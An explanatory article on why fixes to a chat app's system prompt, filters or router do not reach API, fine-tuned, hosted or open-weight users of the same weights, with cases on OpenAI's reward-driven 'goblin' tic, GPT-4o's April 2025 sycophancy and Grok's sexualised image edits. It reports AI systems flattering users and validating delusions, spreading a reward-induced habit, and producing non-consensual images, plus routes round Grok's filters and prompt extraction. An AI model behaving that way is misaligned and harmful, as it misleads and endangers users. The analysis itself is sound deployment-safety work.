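# Why fixes to a chat app miss API, fine-tuning and open-weight users of the same model

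## What determines how a deployed model behaves, and who controls it?

A deployed AI model's behavior depends on its trained weights and the software around them. The company that trained the model controls both only in its own products, so a fix it makes in its chat app can miss people who use the same model elsewhere.

The models discussed here are mostly large language models, the programs behind assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. People use these models through several channels. The best known is the chat app, a first-party product, meaning that the company that trained the model also runs the app. Other businesses build the model into their own software through an API, an interface that lets their programs send requests to the model and receive its answers. Some of these customers train the model further on their own examples to produce a fine-tuned model. Customers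 can also use a host, a company such as Amazon that runs models on its own servers for others. Some developers publish a model's weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

A behavior fix is any change meant to stop or reduce an unwanted behavior of a deployed model, such as flattering users or giving dangerous advice. A fix's reach is the share of the model's use that it applies to, and this depends heavily on which part of the system the developer changed.

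### The parts of the system

The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a typical chat model has billions of them. They hold what the model has learned, including how it tends to respond. Only further training or direct editing changes them, so they stay the same however many conversations the model has with users.

A system prompt is a set of written instructions that a product's operator places before the user's message. Every conversation in the Claude apps starts with one. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that it supplies recent facts, such as the names of current products, and encourages habits such as discussing topics objectively. It also says that updates to the prompt do not apply to the Claude API. One app can have several system prompts at once. Anthropic publishes the version for some chats with web search turned off and uses others elsewhere.

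API customers write their own instructions. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize a system message over a developer message (the text an outside developer attaches to every request), and a developer message over whatever the end user types. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for a model released that August, also describes the main weakness of using system prompts for fixes. They are easy to modify, but they affect the model's output less than changes in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds.

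An app-level filter runs in one product, outside the model, and checks the model's inputs or outputs. It is often a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as harmless and dangerous. An input filter can stop a request before the model receives it, while an output filter keeps the user from seeing a bad answer the model has already generated.

Some products also have a router, software that selects which model answers each message. GPT-5 came to ChatGPT as a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for hard ones, with a router choosing between them. The router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and requests such as "think hard about this". After a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models answered instead. In the API, OpenAI gave customers direct access to the reasoning models, so the customer's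 own software chose the model.

A router can itself serve as a behavior fix. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a test in which the app could switch to a different model when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. He said the switch is temporary and the router decides message by message (quoted by the blogger Willison, 2025). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the fast "Instant" setting on the Plus and Pro plans no longer moves up to more thinking for a complex request, but the app can still switch automatically for safety.

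### The same picture in symbols

A language model does not store one answer to each question. It assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the software that runs the model draws one:

$$y \sim p_\theta(y \mid s, x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s$ for the system prompt, $x$ for the user's message (with any earlier turns of the conversation) and $y$ for the answer. The draw happens piece by piece. The model generates a short unit of text, a token, then the next one given everything so far, which makes the probability of a whole answer a product:

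$$p_\theta(y \mid s, x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid s, x, y_{<t})$$

The system prompt appears in every factor, so a few sentences of instruction can affect the entire answer. The filter runs afterwards, and the user sees $f(x, y)$, which is either $y$ or a replacement such as a refusal. (An input filter uses only $x$.) If there is a router $r$, it first picks a model number $k = r(x)$, and the weights $\theta_k$ then produce the answer.

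A fix can change $s$, $f$, $r$ or $\theta$, but only a change to $\theta$ alters the model itself. Suppose that under the app's system prompt a model gives a harmful answer to a certain question 2% of the time, and the developer adds an output filter to the app that catches 90% of those answers. App users now see a harmful answer 0.2% of the time, but the distribution $p_\theta$ is unchanged. A customer who sends the same question through the API, with a different system prompt and without the filter, gets harmful answers at whatever rate the weights produce for that prompt, which is the same rate as before the fix.

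A new system prompt changes the model's output probabilities, but only for requests that contain it. A router fix sends the troublesome question to $\theta_2$ instead of $\theta_1$, but anyone who calls $\theta_1$ directly still gets the old behavior.

Retraining may fully fix the model's behavior, but it produces a second set of weights, $\theta'$, which exists alongside the first. Someone still has to move each user from the old weights to the new ones.

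### Snapshots, aliases and shutdown

Whether customers move to newer weights automatically depends on the model name their software sends with each request. Some names refer to a snapshot, a fixed version of a model's weights, usually labeled with a date, that customers can keep using until the provider shuts it down. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to newer weights without customers changing anything.

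On January 13, 2026, OpenAI pointed gpt-realtime-mini, the alias for its small voice model, to weights dated December 15, 2025, according to its *Changelog*. Software that used the alias switched to the new weights without any change to its code. Customers could still get the earlier version by using its snapshot name, gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06. Another alias, chat-latest, follows the model that paying ChatGPT users get, and OpenAI last updated it on November 24, 2026. However, OpenAI recommends that API customers use the GPT-6.2 models in finished products.

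Google likewise distinguishes the stable name gemini-3.5-flash from the alias gemini-flash-latest, which it points to each new release after two weeks' notice by email.

Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, although its name has no date and looks like an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that such names are aliases, and states that the company does not update the weights behind them and gives an improved version a new name. The older claude-sonnet-4-5, by contrast, was an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model.

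A provider has some ways to change what API customers get without changing the model's weights or name, because it also runs the systems around the weights. Anthropic says it can change request routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the procedure for drawing $y$) under the same model name, and that such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. Some of these changes affect only speed. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers and stated that the weights were unchanged. Others affect quality. In September, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in two GPT-6 models and advised customers who send images to rerun their tests.

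Providers eventually retire old weights in two steps. They first announce that they will stop serving a model, which is called deprecation, and later shut it down. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI deprecated two GPT-4o snapshots, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20, and set their shutdown for January 14, 2027. During those three months, both snapshots work as before and keep any unwanted behavior that nobody has fixed. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity that keeps a model running for them after shutdown.

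In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires, or shuts down, a publicly released model. It gave about that much notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5, announcing on September 30, 2026, that it would retire the model on November 30.

### Who controls what in each channel

The table shows who holds each control. "Developer" means the company that trained the model, and "customer" means the business that builds something with it.

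| Channel | Who sets the system prompt ($s$) | Who runs the filter ($f$) | Who can replace the weights ($\theta$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party app | The developer | The developer | The developer, at any time |
| API by alias | The customer | The customer; the developer also checks some traffic | The developer, by repointing the alias |
| API by snapshot | The customer | The customer; the developer also checks some traffic | The customer, by calling another name; the developer can shut the snapshot down |
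| Fine-tuned model | The customer | The customer; the developer also checks some traffic | The customer, by training again from a newer base model; the developer can shut the old base model down |
| Cloud host | The host's customer | The host and its customer | The host decides which versions it offers and for how long; the customer picks among them |
| Downloaded copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy, if anyone does | Whoever runs the copy |

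The row for the API by snapshot would cover, for example, a travel agency whose booking assistant calls gpt-4o-2024-11-20. The agency's programmers write the system prompt and decide whether to filter what the assistant shows to travelers, although OpenAI may check some of the requests on its side. The weights stay the same until someone at the agency puts a different model name in the code. If nobody does, the assistant stops working on January 14, 2027. A change to ChatGPT's system prompt would not affect the agency's system prompt, filters or weights.

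The row for fine-tuned models differs from this mainly in its last column. The customer's weights started as a copy of the provider's base model, and further training then changed them. If the provider later improves the base model, the customer's copy stays as it was. But fine-tuned versions of the models that OpenAI is retiring shut down on the same schedule as their base models.

The third column's heading can mislead, because developers also filter outside apps by running classifiers on API traffic. When it introduced GPT-5, OpenAI began sorting API requests to the model by risk. If an organization repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organization loses access to the model. OpenAI can also act against a single end user if the customer labels its requests with a stable identifier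 for each person. It may delay the answer while it checks a suspected violation further, or block the person entirely if the violation is clear.

These API checks cover a fairly narrow set of dangers. The blocks on individual users currently apply to risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes extra automated checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API. A customer cannot assume that the API filters out faults such as flattery before responses reach the customer's own users.

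Hosts add another company between a model's developer and its users. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers other companies' models through a service named Bedrock. It runs them in accounts that the model providers cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS also runs its own automated abuse detection there and sets its own end-of-life dates for the models. A host's dates can differ from the developer's by months. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on its own API on April 20, 2026, while Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gave August 23 as the model's shutdown date on Google Cloud.

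Customers who use Claude through the same cloud company can still be in different rows. Anthropic operates one Claude service on AWS and another on Google Cloud, and its own retirement dates apply to both. Amazon operates Bedrock, which also offers Claude, and Google operates a separate Claude service on its cloud. Two customers who say they get Claude "through Amazon" may therefore depend on different companies for the same control.

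Once someone downloads a model's weights, the developer no longer controls that copy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could train away the refusals of these open-weight models, and that OpenAI would have no way to add protections or revoke access. Businesses that run the models may need to build their own versions of the safeguards already included in OpenAI's API and products. OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems around the released weights.

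## Why does a prompt or filter fix stay in the product where it was made?

System prompts and filters are not part of a model's weights, so two products from the same company can share one set of weights and behave differently. Fixing one product's prompt or filter does not change the other product.

In the earlier notation, each product $c$ has its own system prompt $s_c$ and filter $f_c$, but all products share the weights $\theta$. Suppose product $c$ supplies a share $w_c$ of all the model's answers, and a fraction $q_c$ of its answers show some unwanted behavior. The overall rate is then $Q = \sum_c w_c q_c$. A fix that lowers the rate in product $a$ from $q_a$ to $q_a'$ lowers $Q$ by $w_a(q_a - q_a')$. So the benefit depends on the product's share of answers and on how common the behavior was there before the fix.

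Two cases from early 2026 illustrate this. OpenAI used a prompt to suppress a comic verbal habit. In a far more serious case, X and xAI restricted a chatbot that was making sexualized images of real people.

### How a reward for one personality spread goblins

ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, a ready-made system prompt that users could select to set the tone of their conversations. Its instructions were to be a playful and wise mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train its models to carry out such prompts well. In this kind of training, the model writes many answers, a reward signal scores them, and the weights change to make high-scoring answers more likely.

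OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this training led the company's models to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The reward for the Nerdy style had unintentionally given such metaphors especially high scores.

The company found the faulty reward by comparing pairs of answers to the same task, one with "goblin" or "gremlin" in it and one without. The Nerdy reward stood out at once. It scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. (That figure counts datasets, so it does not reveal how large the advantage was in each.)

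This explained the goblins in Nerdy conversations, but people who had never chosen Nerdy were getting them too. A simplified formula for one step of reinforcement learning helps to explain how that could happen:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid s_N, x)}\big[R(y)\big]$$

Here $s_N$ is the Nerdy prompt, $R(y)$ is the reward for an answer and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The expectation is the average reward for answers written under the Nerdy prompt, and the step moves the weights in a direction that raises it. The calculation uses only Nerdy answers, but the model uses the new weights $\theta'$ under every prompt, so $p_{\theta'}(y \mid s, x)$ can also change when $s$ is a different prompt.

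To check whether the habit had transferred this way, OpenAI tracked the rate of creature words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To use invented numbers, if the share of Nerdy answers with a goblin in them had risen from 1% to 4%, the share of other answers with one might have risen from 0.02% to about 0.08%. The second rise is tiny in absolute terms, but it applies to far more conversations.

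Later training probably spread the habit further. Developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. If some of the samples mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them from the start, and its own answers may then become samples. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

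OpenAI's evidence for this account is fairly strong, though the company says only that it "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the faulty reward and compare the results, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. Still, the audit singled out one reward, the rates rose together, and the fine-tuning data contained the creature words. Together, these findings make a different main cause unlikely.

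### How much of the habit belonged to "Nerdy"?

After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, and the investigation did not find the cause.

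The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI launched in March 2026. This time the company broke down the mentions by personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the average, and the ratio of the two rates is

$$\frac{0.667 / 0.025}{0.333 / 0.975} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

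On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. Some of that gap may come from the users rather than the prompt, since people who pick a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games.

By a rough estimate from the same figures, if Nerdy were removed and all its users had switched to another personality and then seen goblins at the ordinary rate, mentions would have dropped to about 34% of their former level. Removing Nerdy could have this large an effect, even though it directly affected only one response in 40, because the behavior was so concentrated there ($w_a$ was small, but $q_a$ was much higher than for the rest).

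The remaining third of the goblins appeared under system prompts that did not ask for a nerdy style, so no change to the Nerdy prompt could remove them.

### Three fixes and the people they reached

OpenAI retired ChatGPT's Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins and gremlins then fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking's traffic. The change directly affected only ChatGPT users who had selected Nerdy. Users of other personalities had the same prompts and model weights as before, so they kept getting the same kind of answers. An API customer who had written a similar playful prompt would also have seen no change, because OpenAI had removed its own prompt without changing how the model responded to such prompts.

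OpenAI also changed its training by removing the reward that favored creatures and filtering creature words out of the training data. This fix addresses the cause and can help users in every channel, since it produces weights without the habit. But it applies only to models trained afterwards, and each user has to switch to one of them. OpenAI's April account gives no goblin rates for a model trained with the corrected reward and data, so it does not establish how well the change worked.

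OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and released the model on April 23, weeks after retiring the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often in real use than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left the Nerdy conversations out of the comparison. This is good evidence that the habit was in the model's weights, so removing the prompt that first encouraged it was no longer enough.

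OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI then added a line to Codex's system prompt that bans mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, and any other animal or creature that is not "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The list matches the tics OpenAI had found in the fine-tuning data and does not include frogs. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* noted that the line appears twice in the instructions, which OpenAI had published with the code for the command-line version of Codex.

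The public learned about the habit largely through this line. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reproduced a post in which the business professor Ethan Mollick reasoned that companies usually keep such prompts as short as possible, so the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without the line.

The instruction is easy to remove because it is only text that Codex sends with each request. Codex stores the instructions for each model in a file on the user's computer. OpenAI published a short command for people who wanted the creatures back. It copies GPT-5.5's instructions from that file, deletes every line containing "goblins" and starts Codex with the rest, without changing the model's weights.

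| Fix | What OpenAI changed | Whom it reached | Whom it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retiring "Nerdy" (mid-March 2026) | One of ChatGPT's system prompts | ChatGPT users who had chosen Nerdy | ChatGPT users with other personalities; users of other products and the API |
| Instructing Codex (April 2026) | Codex's system prompt for GPT-5.5 | People using GPT-5.5 in Codex | People using GPT-5.5 through ChatGPT, the API or other tools |
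| Correcting the reward and data (after OpenAI found the cause) | The training of later models | Users of those later models, in any channel | Anyone still using GPT-5.5 or an older model |

OpenAI probably had little choice about the order. Repairing GPT-5.5 itself would have meant more training and testing just before a release, all to remove a quirk that some users enjoyed. Adding a sentence to a prompt takes almost no work. A developer whose model had a more harmful habit could be tempted to make the same choice, and users outside the product would then suffer more from it.

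### GPT-5.5 outside Codex

Several people used GPT-5.5 without the Codex instruction that week, and their reports give some idea of what it was covering up.

Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of different models, posted a chart of how often successive GPT models had used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words on its site. Arena confirmed the trend and added that it gave the models no instruction against gremlins, so its visitors were seeing GPT-5.5 "run free". This is the most useful outside evidence because it comes from ordinary traffic across several generations of models, none of which Arena helped train. However, Arena's visitors are not typical users, and many come to test models with unusual prompts.

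Other reports came from users of OpenClaw, a tool that lets a model operate a computer and its apps. Barron Roth, who works at Google, searched his chat logs with agents running on GPT-5.5 and found that at least one had used "goblin" several times in one day. Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, replied to Roth that this was "one of the reasons" for the instruction. According to *OpenAI Really Wants Codex to Shut Up About Goblins*, another user said the model kept calling bugs gremlins and goblins. The article also says that OpenAI had acquired OpenClaw in February. If so, the habit appeared in a tool OpenAI owned, while the instruction against it was in Codex.

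These are anecdotes, and people who see no goblins seldom post about it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small test that took about an hour and used five GPT models through the API. The author sent each prompt ten times with no system prompt and ten times with the Codex system prompt, always with reasoning set to high. One prompt asked for a creature beginning with G, another asked for a favorite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", and a third asked what the model would like to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. The table gives the number of answers out of ten that mentioned goblins, first without the Codex prompt and then with it.

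| Model | Creature beginning with G | Favorite "g…n" word | Fantasy conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 → 1 | 8 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 → 3 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

GPT-5.5, the model that needed the instruction, never mentioned a goblin. The author also asked the creature question five times in the ChatGPT app and got three gorillas, a giraffe and a gecko.

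This does not contradict OpenAI's account, because the test could easily have missed the habit. If GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in 2% of its answers, the chance of seeing none in 30 answers without the Codex prompt would be $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. A person who got 50 answers a day from such a model would see goblins mentioned about once a day. Statistically, zero out of 30 rules out only an average rate above about 10% on these prompts.

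The prompts were also a poor match for the behavior. OpenAI had described creatures turning up in metaphors, but two of the three prompts asked for a single word, which leaves no room for a metaphor. The OpenClaw reports came from long working sessions in which the tool adds many instructions, often including a persona. One commenter on the LessWrong post had used their personal settings to ask ChatGPT for a wry sense of humor. After they told GPT-5.5 that they liked a goblin remark, goblins and tiny hats appeared in every other turn. Another commenter tried for a few minutes to get goblins and got none.

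The test is more informative about the prompt. Across all five models, goblins appeared in 18 of 150 answers without the Codex prompt and in 4 of 150 with it. Most of the difference comes from GPT-5.2, which went from 13 goblins to one. That fits the idea that the text works on whatever model receives it, even an older one, as long as someone attaches it to the request. But the Codex prompt is long and mostly about other things, so the goblin line may not deserve all the credit. GPT-5.4 even moved the other way on one question, from no goblins to three. (That question told the model to ignore its system prompt, which may have muddied the result.)

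The Codex prompt also had the side effect of changing the models' stated opinion of goblins. The author asked each model to say in one word whether goblins are good or bad. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.5 answered "Bad" all ten times. With the Codex prompt, it answered "Good" all ten times, and GPT-5.4 went from two "Good" answers to ten. It is unclear which part of the prompt caused this. A developer who checks a model's opinions in one product may get the opposite answer in another, even if both use the same weights.

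The author concluded from these results that the goblins were probably not a product of training on human preferences, and that coding personas sometimes brought them out. OpenAI's April 29 explanation showed that a training reward was the cause, so the first conclusion was wrong. The second was closer, because OpenAI had noticed the habit while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and remarked that Codex is itself "quite nerdy".

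### When a company's own products run different versions

ChatGPT and Codex differed in this case mainly because they had different prompts. They can also run different weights under what looks like the same model name.

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. People using the model in Codex or ChatGPT Work, two other OpenAI products, stayed on the version from July. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the update, calls the two versions "August" and "July". Free users and subscribers to the cheaper Go plan got a different model from either version as their default for everyday chats.

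Any improvement in behavior that OpenAI had trained into the August version would therefore have reached a Plus subscriber using ChatGPT but not the same subscriber using Codex. OpenAI runs both products and could update either at any time. Users would have trouble noticing the difference because the model was named GPT-5.6 Sol in both.

Products can also receive a new model at different times and with different safeguards. On its first day, GPT-5.5 was available in Codex and began to reach paying ChatGPT subscribers, but API customers had to wait. OpenAI said that API deployments "require different safeguards" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The next day, OpenAI (2026) updated the model's system card to describe the safeguards for the API. OpenAI delayed the API release until it had suitable safeguards, but when a model is already in use, people in other channels keep using it while the developer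 works on a fix.

### Grok's image editing

The second case involves a restriction on what users could do with a product. In January 2026, people could reach the image tools of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, in several ways. On Musk's social network X, they could tag Grok's account in a reply to a post, and the account would publicly post an edited picture. They could also use X's own editing feature, either on the desktop site or by long-pressing an image in the mobile app. Outside X, Grok had a separate app and a website.

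Around the turn of the year, many users used Grok to undress people in photographs without their consent. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. TechSpot (2026) cites a report that users were generating 6,700 such images on X every hour. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics analyzed more than 20,000 images made with Grok and found that more than half showed people in "minimal attire". About 2% of those people appeared to be minors.

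The restrictions came in two steps, less than a week apart:

- **January 9.** Grok began telling people on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. Until then, X had offered both for free, with daily limits. The separate Grok app still made pictures for people without a subscription, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).
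- **January 10 to 12.** Indonesia blocked Grok, and Malaysia did the same a day later. Ofcom, the British media regulator, then announced an investigation.
- **January 14.** California's attorney general announced an investigation of his own. X then said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, for paying subscribers as well as everyone else. It also introduced a geoblock, a restriction based on the user's location, on generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing wherever such images are illegal.
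- **By about January 15.** Reporters at The Verge found that people in Britain could still undress photographs of real women and put them in sexualized poses. They could do this in X's mobile apps and on the websites, with free X and Grok accounts.

TechSpot found that the January 9 restriction stopped only free users, and only when they made an image request in a public reply to Grok. They could still edit pictures on X's desktop site or with a long press in the app, and the separate Grok app had not changed. Kapoor reported that xAI imposed the restriction to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. The limit controlled access to the feature without changing what the feature would produce.

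It probably made sense to start with public replies, which had caused the outcry. They showed the images to everyone who read the conversation, often including the woman pictured. Blocking the images there could reduce the public humiliation even if people kept making them in private. It did less for someone whose photograph a stranger had edited in the app, since the stranger could still save the result and send it to others.

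The measures of January 14 went further, but they also differed by product and by place. X described the ban on editing as covering "the Grok account", with no exception for any country. The geoblock covered both the account and "Grok in X", but only in places where such images were illegal. The filter $f_c$ then depended on the user's location as well as the product. Two people could send the same request to the same model and get different results because one was in London and the other was somewhere with no such law.

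The geoblock applied in Britain, among other places, and X said it had introduced it there to comply with British law on intimate deepfakes. People who tried to make such images sometimes got a message that Grok could not generate them. The Verge's findings therefore point to two separate faults. Some of the images came from X's own apps, where the geoblock was supposed to apply. Free Grok accounts also produced them, which suggests that the protection outside X was weaker or missing. The reporters' trials, which lasted a day or so, were too short to measure how often the block failed, but they show that ordinary users could still get such images without paying.

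X called its changes "technological measures" and did not explain how they worked. They seem to be checks within particular products, because if xAI had retrained the image model to refuse these requests, users would have seen refusals in the Grok app and on the website too. This inference applies only to mid-January, and xAI may have changed any of these products later.

Improving a filter doesn't help with requests that never pass through it, which need a filter on their own route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of abusive requests go through public replies and 60% through other routes, and that a filter on the replies blocks 90% of the abusive requests that reach it. It then blocks 36% of all abusive requests. Perfecting it would raise that to only 40%, while putting the same filter on every route would raise it to 90%.

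Even the 36% figure holds only if people give up when a request is blocked, and someone who wants to undress a person in a photograph has good reason to try another app. If half of the blocked requests succeeded by another route, the filter on public replies would prevent only 18% of the abuse. The Codex fix could be fully effective within Codex because nobody went to another OpenAI product to get more goblins.

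## Does a fix in the chat app reach developers who use the API?

Whether a fix in the chat app reaches API developers depends on what the fix changed. An edit to the app's system prompt does not reach them. New weights reach developers who call the model through an alias once the provider points the alias to those weights. If the provider releases the new weights only under a new snapshot name, only developers who switch to that name get them.

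Anthropic's documentation confirms the first of these rules for Claude. Customers could paste the apps' published prompt into their own API requests, but they would have to do so again after every change, and Anthropic does not publish every version.

### Prompt updates and weight updates

On January 22, 2026, OpenAI edited the system prompt behind the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, then the fast model in ChatGPT, to make it more conversational. On February 10, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it updated GPT-5.2 Instant "in ChatGPT and the API" to give answers a more measured tone. It also pointed the API alias gpt-5.2-chat-latest to the new model that day. Customers who used that alias got the February change automatically, but they did not get the January change because they had never used ChatGPT's system prompt.

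An alias may follow the app for only one generation of models. When ChatGPT moved to GPT-5.3 Instant in March, OpenAI gave API customers a new alias for it, gpt-5.3-chat-latest. Two weeks later, OpenAI updated that model to cut teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…" and pointed the alias to the new version. A customer still calling gpt-5.2-chat-latest would have missed this update, even though that name also ends in "latest". In May, OpenAI introduced chat-latest, an alias with no version number that moves from one generation to the next.

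With dated snapshots, developers can get the same improvement at very different times. OpenAI released new weights for its small voice model on December 15, 2025. Customers could switch to them by hand that day, while those using the alias were moved 29 days later. The old October snapshot stayed available until July 23, 2026, the shutdown date listed in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, 220 days after the new weights were released.

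The reach of such an update on day $t$ is

$$R(t) = m(t) + a \cdot \mathbf{1}[t \ge T_a]$$

where $m(t)$ is the share of use that customers have moved by hand, $a$ is the share that goes through the alias, and $T_a$ is the day on which the provider repoints it. (The last factor is 0 before that day and 1 afterwards.) Suppose that 10% of requests come from customers who switch at once, 60% go through the alias and 30% name the old snapshot. The new weights then reach 10% of use for the first 29 days and 70% from then until day 220. The shutdown does not deliver the update to the last 30%. Their requests simply fail until somebody chooses another model.

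API customers cannot always tell which updates they have received. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI announced for ChatGPT users that it had updated GPT-5 Instant to recognize signs of emotional distress more accurately and point people to crisis services. API customers had an alias for ChatGPT's model, gpt-5-chat-latest, but OpenAI's API changelog lists no change to it that month. The alias may still have received the update, because the changelog also omits a March 2025 update to an earlier alias that the release notes confirm. A company running a counseling app on gpt-5-chat-latest would have had to test the model to find out.

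### The flattering GPT-4o of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until August 2025. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version, and it finished the rollout the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes a case in which a user pretended to have paranoid delusions and GPT-4o praised their clarity.

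The fault was in the weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The automated test results looked good and a small group of trial users liked the model, though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. None of the tests before launch measured sycophancy.

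The first of OpenAI's two fixes was an edit to ChatGPT's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27. Willison (2025) published a comparison of the old and new prompts, which a jailbreaker had extracted from the app. The edit replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, first described the problem as an unintended effect of the original prompt and said the company had found a remedy. OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" line was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround.

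The problem was in the model's weights, so it affected every product that used them, whatever its prompt. If the chat app's prompt had been the cause, API customers would not have had the problem, because they write their own prompts.

The second fix replaced the weights by returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o. OpenAI began the rollback on Monday and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Free users had the old version back overnight and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). In an online question session hours after the rollback, Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, called system prompts too blunt a tool for nuanced behavior such as disagreeing gracefully.

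OpenAI's accounts do not mention which API names received the faulty version. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, refers only to rolling back the update "in ChatGPT". The only likely candidate is chatgpt-4o-latest. When OpenAI launched this alias in August 2024, it said the name would point to the latest GPT-4o model used by ChatGPT. The Decoder reported on April 26, after the faulty version was released, that it still did. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) found that OpenAI never released a dated snapshot of any GPT-4o version later than November 2024, so no dated name could have carried the update.

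| How people reached GPT-4o | Faulty weights | Prompt edit | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| API, chatgpt-4o-latest | Very probably | No | Very probably |
| API, dated snapshots from 2024 | No | No | Did not need it |

Customers of the alias were therefore probably worst off for a day or so. They had the flattering weights without the system prompt line that restrained them in ChatGPT, and had to wait for the rollback unless they added a similar line themselves. By April 29 they could have copied OpenAI's line from Willison's blog. To do either, they had to notice the problem and know that their alias was affected. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update proactively and that its release notes lacked detail.

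Customers on the dated snapshots received neither the fault nor the two fixes, so staying on an older version protected them. The Decoder mentioned another stable option, the GPT-4.1 series, which OpenAI had released in the API that month and did not add to ChatGPT until May.

Staying on a snapshot is a good way to avoid sudden bad updates, but it also preserves the snapshot's old faults. Suppose the April update spoiled 20% of answers (an invented rate) for five days. Someone who stays on the November 2024 snapshot from its release to its shutdown in January 2027 will use it for 785 days. Over that time, an old fault in only 0.13% of answers would do as much damage, assuming steady use and equally harmful answers. A customer who stays on a snapshot for years therefore needs to know that it has no serious faults of its own.

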